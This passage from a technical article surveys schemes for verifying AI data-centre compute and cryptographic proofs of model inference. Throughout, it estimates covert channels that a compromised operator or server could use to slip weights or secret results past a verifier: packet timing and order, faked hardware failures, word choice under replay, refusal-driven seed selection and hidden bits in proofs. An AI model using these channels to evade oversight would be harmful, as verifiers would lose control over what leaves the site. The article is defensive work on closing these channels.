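Nobody has yet built the device. A software simulation of the warden handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other groups have built wardens that run at that speed, so the main open question is whether the whole system withstands attack.

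### What still gets through

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate three kinds of leak that remain after the warden rewrites the headers: timing, faked failures and the text the model generates.

If the device releases packets every 10 milliseconds, a 100-gigabit link can send up to 625,000 small packets in each interval. An attacker who controls how many packets leave can convey log₂ 625,000 ≈ 19 bits per interval, or about 20 megabytes a day. The order of the packets can carry far more, up to about 11 million bits per interval if each packet belongs to a different connection. The warden can close both channels by fixing the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections. The attacker can still choose when to open and close connections, but this conveys much less.

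| Channel | Estimated capacity | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets per interval | 19 bits, or about 20 MB per day on one link | A fixed number of packets per connection |
| Order of packets | Potentially very high | A fixed order set by the warden |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | Looking for unusual failure rates, injecting fake failures |
| Choice of words under replay | 40 million bits per second from 200,000 GPUs | More exact replay |

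Once the warden has fixed the timing and order, the choice of words is by far the largest channel. Its size depends on the 0.1 bits per token that remain when replay tolerates rounding. The bit-exact replay described earlier would remove most of it, and Cankaya notes that an operator could then no longer blame a mismatch on numerical noise.

Payloads can also contain data that nobody can recompute, such as precise times, chip temperatures and fan speeds. The warden leaves this data alone, so the agreement between the two sides has to limit it.

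These estimates assume that data can leave only through the device. In the first arrangement, the provider can search its own building for transmitters. In the third, the provider is the suspect and controls the building, so it could signal by radio, through the power supply or even with heat. The verifier therefore needs inspectors or sensors on site, which Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues leave to others.

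A low limit on leakage is also less reassuring in the third arrangement than in the first. Someone stealing weights has to get many gigabytes out, but the result of a secret project may be very short. An operator that secretly tested 1,000 designs could identify the best one in ten bits, which fit into a single faked failure. The verifier therefore also has to look for the hidden computation.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much a verifier can learn by comparing the cluster's electricity use with its declared work. The verifier can rerun the declared work on its own machines and measure the energy used, although a different chip or cooling system changes the result slightly. But the operator can choose number formats and data for the hidden work that use little energy per operation, and a power meter cannot detect that choice.

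### What the prover has to fear

The verifier receives only hashes. It can't compute the original text from a hash, but it can guess a text, hash it and see whether the result matches. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, trying all 200,000 tokens would take almost no time.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate how long a passage must be to prevent this. A chip built for Bitcoin mining can compute about 200 trillion hashes per second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ per month. If the verifier must consider 1,000 plausible tokens at each position, it can search all passages of almost seven tokens in a month. They therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at once, or hashing many packets (for example, 100) together.

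A hash over ten tokens may not hide them, because a verifier with a good language model could try the most likely passages first. At the 2.9 bits per token estimated earlier from compressed chat text, ten tokens contain about 29 bits, so a typical passage might take about a billion guesses. A hundred tokens would contain about 290 bits, which is too many for any search. Details that the verifier doesn't know, such as exact times inside the payload, also make guessing harder, but these are the same unverifiable details that the agreement should limit.

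The danger is larger when the operator must hand over prompts, answers and weights for a check. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system in which each side supplies computers it trusts, both sets repeat the work, and the two sides compare the results. Cankaya also requires that confidential data never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form.

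### Limiting unexplained information

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) starts from a similar design, in which all traffic passes through an *interlock* that belongs to the verifier and records commitments to the encrypted data. From time to time, the verifier picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less unexplained information the output can carry.

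We can measure that room by surprisal, as in Theorem 5.1. If the permitted computation gives the token at position *t* a probability of *Q*(*y*_t), the unexplained information in the answer is

*U* = −Σ log₂ *Q*(*y*_t)

By the same counting argument, an operator that stays within a limit of *U* bits can convey at most *U* bits per answer. Suppose replay predicts 490 of an answer's 500 tokens with 99% probability and the other ten with 50%. Then *U* is about 17 bits, or 0.034 per token. If the verifier had no seed and could only judge which tokens were likely, *U* would be closer to 1,450 bits, or 2.9 per token.

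Anything the operator reveals only after the verifier asks must also count as unexplained. A 256-bit seed that the operator picks for each answer adds about 0.5 bits per token, five times as much as ordinary replay leaves unexplained. The seed should therefore come from coin flips or from the recorded inputs. The same applies to the batch sizes that exact replay requires.

With this approach, the verifier does not need to establish which computation the cluster ran. An operator might have produced the answer with a forbidden computation, but if a permitted one predicts every token, the answer contains no information about the forbidden work. The limit covers only what leaves the building, so it has the same difficulty with ten-bit secrets as the gateway does.

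Petrie and Mühlhäuser present three ways to do the recomputation without exposing the operator's secrets:

- The operator recomputes the output inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. The verifier can then make sure that the machine gets no outside help.
- The verifier recomputes it inside an enclosure that the operator controls. The operator can then make sure that the machine carries nothing away.
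- The operator gives a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it.

The first two require both sides to agree on what may enter and leave a room, while the third relies on mathematics instead of a room. The architecture is still a design with a plan for a prototype, so nobody has measured how low *U* would be in practice.

An agreement might also need to rule out only one kind of work. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing for a property that ordinary inference has but that training a leading model cannot have. A data centre that passed the test could keep the rest of its work private.

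### Commit, prove, check

In a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without listing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof without the weights.

Checking can take much less work than running the model because of methods such as *sumcheck*, which lets a verifier confirm a huge sum without adding it up. Most of a language model's work consists of such sums, since every number in a matrix product is a sum of products.

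Suppose the prover claims that *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy* adds up to 11 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up over *y* only and sends the result as a formula in *x*, which is 2 + 7*x*. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 5. The formula gives 37, so the prover now has to defend that number.
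3. The prover sends *f*(5, *y*) = 11 + 15*y*. At 0 and 1 this gives 11 and 26, which add up to 37.
4. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 4, and the formula gives 71. The verifier computes *f*(5, 4) directly, also gets 71, and accepts.

If the prover had claimed a total of 12, it would have needed a false formula in the first step, such as 2 + 8*x*. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false and true formulas give different values for almost every *x* the verifier might pick. The prover would then have to defend a false number in the next round. Real systems pick *x* from an enormous range of numbers, so the prover has practically no chance of passing by luck. Each round halves the number of cases, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

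*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply this to a whole network. The verifier starts with a claim about the last layer. Sumcheck turns it into a claim about the layer before, and so on back to the input, which the verifier knows. Along the way, the verifier needs the value of a formula built from the weights at a few random points. The prover supplies these values with evidence that they match the commitment. To avoid an exchange of messages, most systems derive the random choices from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far.

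The commitment prevents the provider from giving auditors one model and customers another. The proof removes the need for a trusted processor or a second, honest server. Checking the proof does not require the weights, so a thief cannot steal them from the verifier.

Someone still has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment. Liang and colleagues rely on a trusted registrar and assume that two of the machines involved do not collude. Their proof covers only part of the model's computation and takes some of the intermediate corrections as given, so it does not yet verify a complete inference.

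### The proof systems of 2026

Proofs have usually been too slow for large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the typical overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. Several newer systems have much lower overhead.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token a model generates and was tested on GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves inference for three Qwen models with roughly 30 billion parameters each. Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses 16 billion for each token. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), possible uses range from consumer products to internal security and agreements on the pace of AI development.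 Rinberg is also its first author.

| System | Largest model | Proving speed | Checking | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute, or 174 for GPT-2 | 1 to 3.7 seconds | Hides the model's data |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens in 122 seconds on one GPU | 19 to 56 seconds, with proofs of 106 to 477 MiB | Public weights, integer version of the model |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in batches | Proofs of 18.8 MB | Hides the weights, integer version of the model, does not check sampling |

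The speeds are not directly comparable because DeepProve's include only generated tokens, while those of the other two also include the prompt. DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens per minute when it spreads the work over several machines.

Solberg found that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Sable's best speed for a model with 32 billion parameters is about 65 tokens per second, when it proves four sequences together. At that speed, proving all 500 billion tokens of a large provider's daily output would take about 90,000 GPUs. Proving one answer in a thousand would take about 90 GPUs, which makes proofs practical for random audits.

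Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding on a GPU is too irregular to prove exactly. The provider has to serve that version to its customers. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For the two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks.

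Song avoids this by proving facts about the model the provider actually runs. The prover checks randomly selected small steps of the computation, allowing a little rounding error in each. Under the default settings, however, just under half of an answer's tokens can break the sampling rule without any chance of detection. That may be acceptable for Song's purpose, which is to catch providers that switch models to save money, but it would let a thief leak far too much. If each rule-breaking token carries 2.9 bits, an answer could carry about 1.4 bits per token overall, fourteen times as much as under replay. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth makes the proof take 6.6 times as much work and still allows about 0.3 bits per token.

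In Anchuri and colleagues' scheme, the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers in its computation, and the customer checks only a few random paths from the output back to the input. This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. However, it reveals some of the model's data, and the security argument covers only cases where the provider switches to a model that behaves very differently. A provider that ran the right model but chose its own words from the likely ones would still pass, as it would with the activation fingerprints described earlier.

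### Binding the seed

A proof that covers the model's probabilities but not its choice of words has the same gap, because the server could still pick whichever likely word encodes the stolen data and pass the check every time.

The proof therefore has to include the sampler. But if the server chooses the seed, it can still search for one whose output encodes the stolen data. In Sable, the customer sends a random 256-bit number with the prompt. The seed is a hash of this number, the commitment to the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings, so the server cannot change the seed without changing something the customer checks.

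Sable picks each token by inverse transform sampling using only whole numbers, so exactly one token is correct at each position. The text therefore cannot carry hidden data, even if the customer is an accomplice who picked the random number.

The proof must also show that the answer ended where the stopping rule required. Otherwise, any shortened version of a correct answer would pass, and its length could carry a message, as with faked crashes. Solberg includes the stopping rule in the statement being proved, but FlashProve accepts a shortened answer as complete.

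Refusals are harder to deal with. A server can keep declining a request until the customer retries with a random number that produces a seed the server prefers. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt, or send their random number only after the server has committed to answering. Sable's version of the model is undefined on some inputs, so a server could also claim that a number went out of range. The customer can check that claim if the weights are public.

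### Proofs that carry hidden data

A proof is also a message from the suspect machine, and often a very large one. A 500-token answer takes up about two kilobytes, while a FlashProve proof takes up 18.8 megabytes. If a compromised server could freely choose a thousandth of the bits in such a proof, it could hide 150,000 bits there, compared with about 50 bits in the answer under replay. At that rate, a provider that sent out a million proofs a day would lose a terabyte in less than two months.

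Zero-knowledge proofs offer this kind of choice because they mask the secret data with random numbers. As with Simmons's digital signatures, the sender can pick a valid version that carries a hidden message. In Song's system, for example, the provider chooses the random *salts* that it mixes into its hashes. It can also make several valid proofs and send the one it prefers. Song designs the proof to withstand a malicious provider that uses these choices to try to pass a false answer, but a valid proof of a true answer can still carry a hidden message.

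Leaving out the masks does not solve the problem. Sable's proofs give the server little choice, but each one reveals a small random part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. This does no harm if the weights are public, but a provider that sent out a million such proofs a day for a closed model would reveal its weights in less than half an hour.

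Coin flips help with header fields, but they are less suitable for masks, because a verifier that knew the masks could remove them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues face a similar problem with encryption keys, which can also carry hidden data if the operator chooses them freely. To generate the masks for a proof, the operator could commit to a secret string, receive a random string from the verifier and build the masks from both. It would then have to prove that it had done so, which adds computation to the proof.

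It is simpler to keep the proofs inside the building. A small machine behind the gateway can check each proof and send out one bit, accept or reject. In the first arrangement, this machine would improve on a replay verifier because it needs no copy of the weights. In the third, the verifier could supply the machine and the operator could control the room. Customers in the second arrangement would lose the main benefit, which is being able to check the proofs themselves.
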